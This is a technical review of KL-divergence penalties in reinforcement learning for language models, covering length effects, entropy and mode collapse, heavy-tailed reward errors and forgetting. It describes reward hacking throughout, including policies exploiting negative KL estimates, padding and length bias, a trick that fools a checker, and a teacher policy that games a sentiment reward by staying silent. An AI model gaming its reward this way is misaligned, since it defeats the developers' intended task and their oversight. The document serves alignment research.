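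*Distill Where the Student Goes* recommends averaging the penalty over tokens so that its strength doesn't depend on length. But if the average goes in the reward, the policy can reduce its penalty by writing longer responses. Suppose a 200-token response has a total log-ratio of 10 nats, or 0.05 per token. Adding 800 tokens that are equally likely under the policy and the reference leaves the total at 10 but cuts the average by four fifths, to 0.01.

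### Cheap and expensive changes

A summed penalty also affects which tokens the policy changes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, where a response is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own responses. The policy can exploit this by giving the same answer every time. If the reference gives that answer a probability of 0.01, switching to it adds 4.6 nats to a response's penalty, while changing half of 2,000 reasoning tokens by 0.05 nats each adds 50 nats. The paper proves that the penalty for forcing agreement by changing the reasoning grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length, and recommends leaving the answer tokens out of both the reward's update and the penalty.

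The proof assumes that the policy departs from the reference by some minimum amount at a fixed fraction of the positions. This assumption can fail when the policy begins by guessing an answer. The reference may also be likely to generate a justification for that answer once it has been stated, in which case the later tokens add very little to the KL penalty.

A policy can also change its response length with only a small KL penalty. Suppose the reference stops after each sentence with probability 0.1, so its responses average 10 sentences. A policy that stops with probability 0.05 averages 20. If it writes each sentence exactly as the reference would, the divergence is 0.017 nats per sentence, or 0.33 nats for the whole response. At β = 0.05, doubling the length reduces the reward by 0.017. The penalty is small because extra text adds to the divergence only where the policy and the reference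 differ. Even a slight preference for long responses in the reward model can outweigh it.

### When the estimate goes negative

The average log-ratio can't be negative when the training program samples from the policy itself. Developers often change the sampling, which may make the average negative and so reward the policy for diverging from the reference model. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns that a model can find it much easier to learn to collect this reward than to learn the task.

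One cause of negative KL estimates is a forced minimum length, which the software enforces by blocking the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the policy puts 0.99 of its probability on that token and shares the remaining 0.01 among the others in the reference's proportions. The sampler must draw one of the others, whose probability under the policy is about a hundredth of its probability under the reference, so the log-ratio is about −4.6. With k1 in the reward and β = 0.05, each such token adds 0.23 to the reward, and 50 of them add 11.5. If the reference gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001, the true divergence at each position is 6.8 nats, while the estimate is −4.6. The resulting policy would also tend to end its responses immediately if it were later used without the minimum.

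The FAQ swaps the high and low probabilities when it describes this case. A version of the same text in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* has them in the correct order and adds a related problem with padding. Software that generates a batch of responses adds padding tokens to the finished ones until the longest is complete. If the code doesn't exclude these tokens from the penalty, the policy can get a bonus by making them improbable.

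Sampling only from the most likely tokens has a similar effect. Suppose the top 50 tokens have a total probability of 0.95 under the reference, and the policy lowers this to 0.5 without changing their proportions. The sampler draws only from those 50, so every sampled token has a log-ratio of −0.64. Hugging Face recommends turning off minimum lengths and all other sampling limits during training. Developers who want to keep these limits can rescale both models' probabilities over the tokens the sampler allows, which makes the average log-ratio non-negative again.

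This danger arises only when k1 is used in the reward. In the minimum-length example, where k1 is −4.6, k3 would be about 94. If k3 were used in the loss, its gradient would push the sampled tokens' probabilities back up.

### Length in trained models

Concern about response length began with RLHF, where *A Long Way to Go* (2023) investigated correlations between length and reward. The problem also occurs with methods that train directly on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained this way kept producing longer responses after their quality had stopped improving.

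A correction for length raised the length-adjusted win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but performance still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the correction may have made the decline worse. At lower KL budgets, the corrected model did worse than the standard one. Length was evidently one of several features the models were exploiting.

Another result from Rafailov and colleagues counts against relying on a strong penalty to prevent this. A response's length predicted its total log-ratio better for smaller models and for models held closer to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to diverge, relies more on simple features. The arithmetic of stopping probabilities may explain why length would be one of them. However, these models learned from fixed pairs of responses, so the pattern may differ in reinforcement learning.

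Developers who want shorter responses usually reward brevity directly. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes length penalties as a primary strategy. One version, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests, gives each correct response a reward of

1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

where σ is the logistic function, α sets the strength, and the mean and standard deviation come from correct responses to the same question. With α = 0.2, a correct response one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.85 and one that much shorter earns 0.95. A wrong response earns nothing at any length. A KL penalty in the reward has none of this selectivity, since it charges right and wrong responses alike and makes no allowance for a question that needs a long answer.

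*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) studied length and KL penalties together, using pairs of constructions that say the same thing in more or fewer words. Without a KL penalty, any length penalty above zero made every run choose the shorter form every time. With a KL penalty, the preference for the shorter form rose more gradually as the length penalty increased. With neither penalty, nothing in the reward favoured either form, and runs drifted to using the shorter one anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed.

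Results from long reasoning are less clear. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, responses grew longest without a KL penalty. The penalised runs included one with the penalty in the loss, where it does not penalise length, so it must have limited response growth by keeping the policy close to the reference model's behaviour. None of these experiments isolates the effect of penalising length, which would require moving the penalty between the reward and the loss while keeping the policy equally close to the reference model.

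### Is the penalty an entropy bonus?

Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both gave this as one of the penalty's purposes. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out the policy's choices are. Expanding the logarithm in the KL formula gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) − H(π)

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy chooses tokens that are unlikely under the reference. Subtracting the penalty from the reward therefore adds β times the entropy but also subtracts β times the cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) calls this identity an equivalence between the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, but the two are equivalent only if the reference gives every token the same probability, which makes the cross-entropy constant.

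A language model is usually far from uniform. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Policy | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL penalty, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.51 |

Removing all the randomness gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference model, while making the choice as random as possible gives 0.51. An entropy bonus would reward the last row most.

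A result on how training changes entropy makes the difference more precise. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that for an idealised form of policy gradient, one update changes the entropy at a given position by approximately

−η × Cov(log π(a), A(a))

where η is the step size, A(a) is the advantage of token a, and Cov is the covariance over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages are already the likely ones, and rises when they are rare.

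An entropy bonus adds −β log π(a) to the advantage, and the KL penalty adds −β log[π(a)/π_ref(a)]. In a choice between two tokens, p is the policy's probability for one of them, s is the policy's log-odds for that token, and s_ref is the reference's. According to the formula, the entropy bonus changes entropy by ηβ × p(1 − p) × s², and the KL penalty changes it by ηβ × p(1 − p) × s(s − s_ref). The table gives both changes in units of ηβ for a reference that gives the token probability 0.9.

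| Policy's probability for the likelier token | Entropy bonus | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.21 | +0.11 |
| 0.9 | +0.43 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +0.15 | −0.24 |

The KL penalty raises the policy's entropy when it has fallen below the reference's, and lowers it when it has risen above. The penalty therefore helps prevent a loss of variety, but works against exploring more widely than the starting model does. Its cross-entropy term also helps by favouring text that is likely under the reference. Without this term, Ziegler and colleagues' model produced gibberish.

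### Entropy collapse

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming with no penalty towards the reference. Entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Two simple constants were enough to relate the validation score R to the entropy H:

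R = −a · exp(H) + b

Under this formula, the score can't rise above b − a, its value when the entropy reaches zero. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. The researchers noted that other models and training data had produced different patterns, so the formula isn't universal.

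They then tried two standard remedies. An entropy bonus was hard to tune: coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 did little, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it steady without improving on the other runs. A KL penalty towards the reference model kept entropy steady, as its defenders claim, but lowered the scores.

Two more selective methods from Cui and colleagues did work. Both restrain only tokens with very high covariance between log-probability and advantage. The top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of the high-covariance tokens out of the update. KL-Cov penalises divergence from the policy that sampled the batch, but only on the highest-ranked tokens, the top 0.2% for the smaller model and the top 0.02% for the larger. The table compares average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

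| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with DAPO's looser clipping | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov, which also produced increasingly long responses. A KL penalty can therefore accompany longer and more varied responses, provided it slows a few updates instead of tying every token to the original model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly applies its strongest KL penalty to tokens with both low entropy and high covariance.

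It is less certain that higher entropy caused the better scores. Jia and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps and added an entropy bonus for the first 500, either in the loss or in the reward. Both versions raised entropy, but after the bonus ended, scores returned to the level of ordinary training and plateaued no higher. The researchers also warn that averaging many runs can make the link between entropy and accuracy look more regular than it is in any single run.

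*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its seven-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method tested. In a run with Clip-Cov, accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every response was then wrong, which left little signal for the run to recover.

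Researchers also disagree about whether an ordinary reference penalty is worth using to preserve entropy. The ProRL researchers kept a weak penalty partly for this purpose, while *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it on the grounds that it often does little for reasoning or harms it.

### A narrow optimum

Even a run that reaches the optimal policy π* may end with little variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often what the objective asks for. From the formula for π*, the odds between two responses are

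π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2)] × exp((r_1 − r_2) / β)

Suppose a reward model scores two good stories 0.90 and 0.95, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. At β = 0.01, the gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the second story over the first by e^5, or about 148, so the optimal policy writes the second 99.3% of the time. Yet people might disagree about which is better, and the gap may be smaller than the reward model's error.

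Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives every option some probability if the reference does, but that probability can be far too small to matter. This answers the stronger claim in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the penalty therefore prevents collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary entropy bonus has the same weakness, because it also turns differences in reward into exponential differences in probability.

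For two responses with different rewards, exactly one β makes them equally likely, provided that the better one is less likely under the reference:

β = (r_2 − r_1) / (log π_ref(y_1) − log π_ref(y_2))

In one simulation, the two good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula balances them at a β of about 0.13. The trained policy favoured the response with the higher reference probability at β = 0.15 and the one with the higher reward at β = 0.10. With many good responses, no single β is likely to balance them all.

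One experiment tested equal rewards by training a three-billion-parameter model to print a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing only one of the numbers. Most of these printed 1, which was already more likely under the base model.

That result only partly fits their explanation. The optimum preserves the base model's preference without strengthening it, so a model at the optimum would print only 1s if the base model almost never printed a 2, and it could never favour 2. Any run that settled on 2 must have done so because of the path training took, which is what we would expect if the penalty only slows drift.

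Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum is varied. Among the responses in a batch that score above a threshold, it picks the one the reference finds most likely, z, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

In the three-answer example, with A at 0.08, B at 0.02 and β = 0.1, this raises B's reward by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. The optimal policy then gives A and B the same probability, because the added −β log π_ref(y) cancels the cross-entropy term of the KL penalty for good responses and leaves only the entropy bonus. The usual penalty still applies to bad responses.

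In many of the MARA runs on the integer task, the model produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model against a reward model and tested it on creative questions, scoring its answers with a different reward model.

| Model | Reward on the test | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
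| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the number of kinds, so only the forward version clearly gave more varied answers than GRPO. By another measure, based on differences in meaning, every trained model gave less varied answers than the original.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. This cancels the advantage that a common correct answer has over a rare one in ordinary training. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and can be used only to keep the policy near the reference. Unlike MARA, which changes the policy that training should arrive at, this method removes the pressure during training that makes common answers more common.

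### Forward and reverse KL

A common explanation for the loss of variety is that the reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning it favours one group of likely outputs, whereas the forward KL is mass-covering. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues on these grounds that a different divergence could prevent models from getting worse at finding a correct answer in several attempts. By contrast, *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the penalty more mode-seeking to improve performance.

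The usual illustration of reverse and forward KL fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this happens because a bell curve can't have two peaks. A flexible enough model can match the target exactly under either divergence, and the shape of the target then matters more than the direction of the KL.

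In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) still attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL, but they mean the divergence between the policy and its target, KL(π ‖ π*). The two papers disagree mainly about how flexible a language model is in practice. Dymetman's five-answer example showed that an inflexible model can lose most of its variety when it minimizes this divergence, even if the target is varied.

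Using the forward KL as the penalty changes the optimal policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.95. The table gives the probability of the lower-reward response under each optimal policy.

| β | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 9% |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 | 1% |

When β is small, the forward KL leaves much more probability on the second response, but a distribution that gives it only 1% is still narrow. When GRPO includes k3 in the loss, the penalty already has the gradient of the forward KL at each token, so we can't simply attribute GRPO's losses of variety to a reverse KL penalty.

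The forward KL also puts much of its weight on wrong answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the forward KL into three terms, which cover the overall probability of being correct, how probability is divided among correct answers, and how it is divided among wrong ones. The weights on the last two terms are the reference's probabilities of being right and wrong, respectively. If the reference is right 10% of the time, the correct-answer term gets a weight of 0.1 and the wrong-answer term gets 0.9. The reverse KL splits in the same way but uses the policy's probabilities as weights, so once the policy is right 99% of the time, the correct-answer term gets a weight of 0.99.

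This can make the reverse KL better at preserving variety, at least for a while. In the three-answer example, when training without a penalty reached 99% accuracy, the odds of A over B were 88 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 under the reference. At that point, the reverse KL pulls the log-odds between A and B back towards the reference with a strength of 0.034, and the forward KL with a strength of 0.019. The forward KL's pull becomes the stronger one only when B makes up less than about 1 in 200 correct answers. From there it stays close to 0.02 while the reverse KL's pull fades towards zero, so the forward KL does more to stop B from disappearing.

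## How much behaviour can change within a small divergence

A policy can go from almost never doing something to always doing it with a divergence of only 10 or 20 nats per response. Training software usually reports the divergence as an average per token, so the reported number can be low when responses are long, even if the policy now behaves very differently from the reference.

### The price of a rare behaviour

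Divide all possible responses into those that show some behaviour and those that don't. Let q be the reference's probability of showing it and p the policy's. The chain rule works for groups of responses as well as for tokens, so the full divergence equals the divergence between the group probabilities plus the average divergence within the groups. The second part can't be negative, which gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

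Grouping outcomes therefore cannot increase the divergence. A policy that keeps the reference's proportions within each group meets the bound exactly, so the right-hand side is the smallest divergence that allows the change. The table gives this minimum in nats.

| Policy's probability | Reference: 1 in 1,000 | Reference: 1 in a million | Reference: 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
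| 10% | 0.37 | 1.06 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 | 9.7 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |

A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can become certain with a divergence of 13.8 nats, or reach even odds with 6.2. Over 1,000 tokens, 13.8 nats is less than 0.014 per token, about a thirtieth of the per-token divergence in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. A weakly penalised policy can learn long reasoning because doing so requires little divergence, and the same applies to harmful behaviour.

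The reported number is also an average over prompts. If the behaviour becomes certain on one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average is 0.014 nats per response. A batch of 512 then has a 60% chance of containing no affected prompts.

If the divergence over the whole response to a prompt is below 0.08 nats, a behaviour that started at one in a million can't reach 1% on that prompt. But a limit of 10 nats allows a behaviour that started at 1 in 22,000 to become certain.

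### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even a tiny divergence can be too much if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as a response's true value plus an error. It considers errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

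The construction raises the probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to, for example, 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. Suppose the reference scores above t with probability 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the policy produces such responses 1% of the time, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1 million, it produces them once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is only 0.0003 nats for at least the same gain. Raising the probability to 1/t^0.8 instead makes the average reward grow without limit as t increases, while the divergence still shrinks to zero. With an exponential tail, where the reference scores above t with probability e^−t, raising the probability to 10/t gives a divergence of about 10 nats however high the threshold is.

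If the true value is light-tailed, its average stays at the reference model's level as the divergence vanishes. The catastrophe in the title is therefore that optimisation brings no benefit, though it does not necessarily do harm.

This result doesn't depend on how errors relate to true value, but the reassuring result for light tails does. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of a true value that has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. They also give an example in which dependence spoils a similar result about selecting responses with high scores. True value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, while the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses of middling value, between −1 and 1, and is zero for the rest. The highest scores then come from middling responses with large errors,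 and their average true value settles at 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separately proved that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed error and value to depend on each other. When both are normally distributed and the true value varies more than the error, selecting for a higher score still raises the true value. If the error varies more, it may not. With standard deviations of 1 for value and 2 for error, and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected true value by 0.25. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur on poor responses, and selection drives the true value to its minimum.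 Lighter tails make the decline faster in that example, so the danger can't be judged from the weight of the tail alone.

### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normally distributed, but the larger model's distribution was ambiguous.

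They also searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-reward 1 in 600,000 or so of the reference model's ordinary responses. If rewards are normally distributed, this would raise the average reward by nearly five standard deviations.

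These tests suggest that heavy tails are not a problem on ordinary text, but an optimised policy doesn't write ordinary text. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy to attack a reward model by feeding it token numbers directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, high rewards became more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A second reward model's score of the decoded text rose and then fell.

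If open reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and true value explains it, although they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

A bounded reward prevents the unlimited growth, so the theorem doesn't apply to a checker that returns 0 or 1. But bounding the reward doesn't change how much divergence a rare behaviour requires. If one in a million of the reference model's responses contains a trick that fools the checker, a policy can still use the trick every time with a divergence of 13.8 nats. Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. If a trading agent's rewards are clipped, for example, losses beyond the clipping limit carry no extra penalty.

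### A reference that only imitates people

The penalty measures distance from a model of human text, which can behave differently from the people who wrote that text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference becomes more important as agents become more capable.

Pretraining makes the forward divergence from people to the model small, but this divergence rises very little when the model gives a small probability to things people never do. If people never take an action and the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, the forward divergence is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

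The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any such explanation, another predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event and reward maximisation after it. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the second explanation starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two, so that ratio stays the same until the event happens. A policy that switches to maximising reward therefore adds at most about 13.9 nats to its total KL divergence from the imitator, however long it then runs.

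More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. However, the theorem makes demanding assumptions. It requires an ideal imitator, which nobody can compute, and an agent that can find a strategy that maximises reward.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher talking to a student, whom Mixtral also simulated, and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. They capped the policy's total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation instead of using a β. The policy learned to say nothing. The student then often said nothing back, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The first few empty replies used up much of the allowed divergence, but after them silence was the obvious continuation and added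 almost none.

GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policies and 89% with the 20-nat policies. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher this silent. If they are right, the policy was more than 10 nats from real human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the original model.

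The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference. It assigns each action the lowest probability that action has under any plausible explanation of human behaviour. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the reference uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If the trusted people's true behaviour is among the plausible explanations, a KL limit against this reference is at least as strict as the same limit against those people. No one yet knows how to build such a reference for a language model.

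### Whether training finds these policies

All these bounds describe the worst policy within a given divergence, but training may not reach that policy because a policy gradient learns only from sampled responses. In a run of 1,000 steps with 512 responses each, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per response has a 40% chance of appearing at least once if its probability doesn't change. In the two-outcome model without a penalty, raising a behaviour's probability to one half takes about 75,000 times as long when it starts at one in a million as when it starts at one in ten.

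The search can be easier if the behaviour consists of six choices, each with a probability of one in ten, and each choice earns some reward by itself, because training can then learn them one at a time. A very large reward can also make up for a behaviour's rarity, so heavy tails matter for training as well as for the optimum. GRPO limits this effect because its rescaling caps the advantage of a single outlier among 16 responses at about 3.9.

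Training evidently found the silent teacher easily, but not in every run. One of the four policies with a 10-nat budget earned much less reward than the others, and Cohen and colleagues discarded it as insufficiently optimised. Kwa and colleagues also accept that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow than a policy is to collect huge rewards with almost no divergence.

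A penalty with a weak guarantee can still be useful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a KL penalty did much better than one trained without it when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when the reward model had been fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another response is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, Σ π²/π_ref − 1, which depends on the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. If a quantity has standard deviation σ under the reference, its averages under the policy and the reference differ by at most σ times the square root of this divergence. KL gives no such limit without an assumption about the quantity's tails. For example, if a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 under the reference and the chi-squared divergence is 4, their average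 can shift by at most 0.2.

The table compares the minimum value of three divergences needed to make a one-in-a-million behaviour more likely. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.

| Policy's probability | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

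The KL and Rényi divergences are equal if the behaviour becomes certain, but the Rényi divergence is more than 50 times as large if the behaviour's probability rises only to 1%. A KL penalty is therefore weakest against behaviours that stay uncommon.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for a chi-squared penalty when a policy learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. In one version of their example, half of the reference policy's responses are a safe answer worth 0.5. A good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0 each have a probability of 1 in 2,000, and everything else is worth 0. About 14% of datasets with 1,000 pairs contain neither rare answer, so the learned reward may swap their values. If it does, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.072 gives the bad answer half the time. When a chi-squared penalty is added to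 the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the bad answer 0.4% of the time and the safe one 99%.

The combined penalty was tested by changing one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses KL, and training a one-billion-parameter model to summarise. The table gives win rates against a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared and KL | KL only (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
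| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods did about equally well at their best settings, but a poor choice of β or too much training did far less damage with the combined penalty. The combined penalty was also stronger at any given β, and the experiment involved no sampling from the policy during training, so the result may not carry over to PPO or GRPO.

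However, a chi-squared penalty also holds back rare behaviours that are good. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and β is 0.1. The optimal policy solves it 96% of the time under a KL penalty, but only 1.1% of the time under a chi-squared penalty as Huang and colleagues define it (half the quantity above). With a reliable checker, the chi-squared penalty would therefore be a poor choice.

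How much of this caution is necessary depends on how good the reward is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and true reward are correlated under the reference policy. If the correlation is 0.8, the part of the proxy unrelated to true reward has a standard deviation 0.6 times the proxy's. At a chi-squared divergence of 4, that part can contribute at most 1.2 proxy standard deviations to any gain. If the proxy rises by 1.5 standard deviations, true reward must therefore rise by at least 0.3/0.8, or about 0.4, of its own standard deviation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty weight as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is the correlation, so the penalty can be weaker when the proxy is better. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood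 glucose and RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to the choice of weight than KL penalties and often gave higher true reward.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave a reward model's scores heavy tails by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and judged it with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, the judge's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off, and the same happened at orders 2 and 4 in the attack on token numbers. But all the penalties had a β of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may have come simply from a stronger penalty.

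## Whether base-model behaviours survive training

The KL penalty applies only to responses that the policy writes to the training prompts. If a developer trains a model on mathematics problems, the objective does not measure how the model translates a letter or answers a request for help with a crime. Any protection for those behaviours has to come through the parameters that the model uses for every task.

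Training on mathematics can also damage a model's translations, because the same parameters produce both. If the model stored a separate table of probabilities for every prompt, its translations would stay unchanged with or without a KL penalty. The penalty helps protect translations only if an update that changes them also changes the model's outputs on mathematics prompts in a way that increases the penalty.

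Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, give a formula that makes this precise. They study supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, but the formula holds for any small change Δθ in the parameters. The average divergence between the old and new models on a set of prompts is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's outputs on those prompts respond to changes in the parameters. Each set of prompts has its own F.

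Suppose a model has two parameters, and training changes them by a and b. The KL divergence is ½(a² + b²) on the training prompts and ½(a² + 100b²) on chat prompts. Changing either parameter by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.005 nats on the training prompts, so the penalty is the same for both. On the chat prompts, the same change produces 100 times as much divergence when made to the second parameter as when made to the first.

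If the reward rises equally fast in both directions, changing each parameter by 0.05 earns the same reward as changing the first by 0.099 and the second by 0.001. The equal changes give a divergence of 0.0025 on the training prompts and 0.126 on the chat prompts, while the unequal changes give 0.005 on both. A policy can therefore diverge more on the training prompts, where the penalty is measured, and still forget less. Jung and colleagues derive the best update under a limit on divergence on other prompts, and choose training examples that approximate it.

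To tell whether a KL penalty preserves a behaviour or only delays its loss, we can compare models trained with and without the penalty when they reach the same reward. If the penalty only slows training, both models should retain the behaviour equally well. Long runs provide another test, because slowing training gives little protection once the run is long enough. Few studies make either comparison cleanly.

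### InstructGPT's regressions

Despite its penalty, InstructGPT lost some abilities, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To try to restore them, Ouyang and colleagues raised β from its usual 0.02 to as much as 2. The reward on validation prompts fell significantly, and scores on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, still did not fully recover. Using GPT-3 as the reference gave similar results.

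Mixing in pretraining gradients preserved more of the model's abilities than a KL penalty on the reinforcement learning prompts did at a similar reward. With a suitable weight on these gradients, the model regained its scores on both tests and lost very little reward. We would expect this if each method best protects behaviour on the kind of text it is applied to, since pretraining text exercises reading ability much more directly than the prompts in InstructGPT's training set do.

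The comparison shows that a stronger penalty was a poor way to recover these abilities. It does not show that the penalty was useless, because it leaves open what an unpenalised policy would have lost by the time it earned the same reward.

### How much a policy forgets without a penalty

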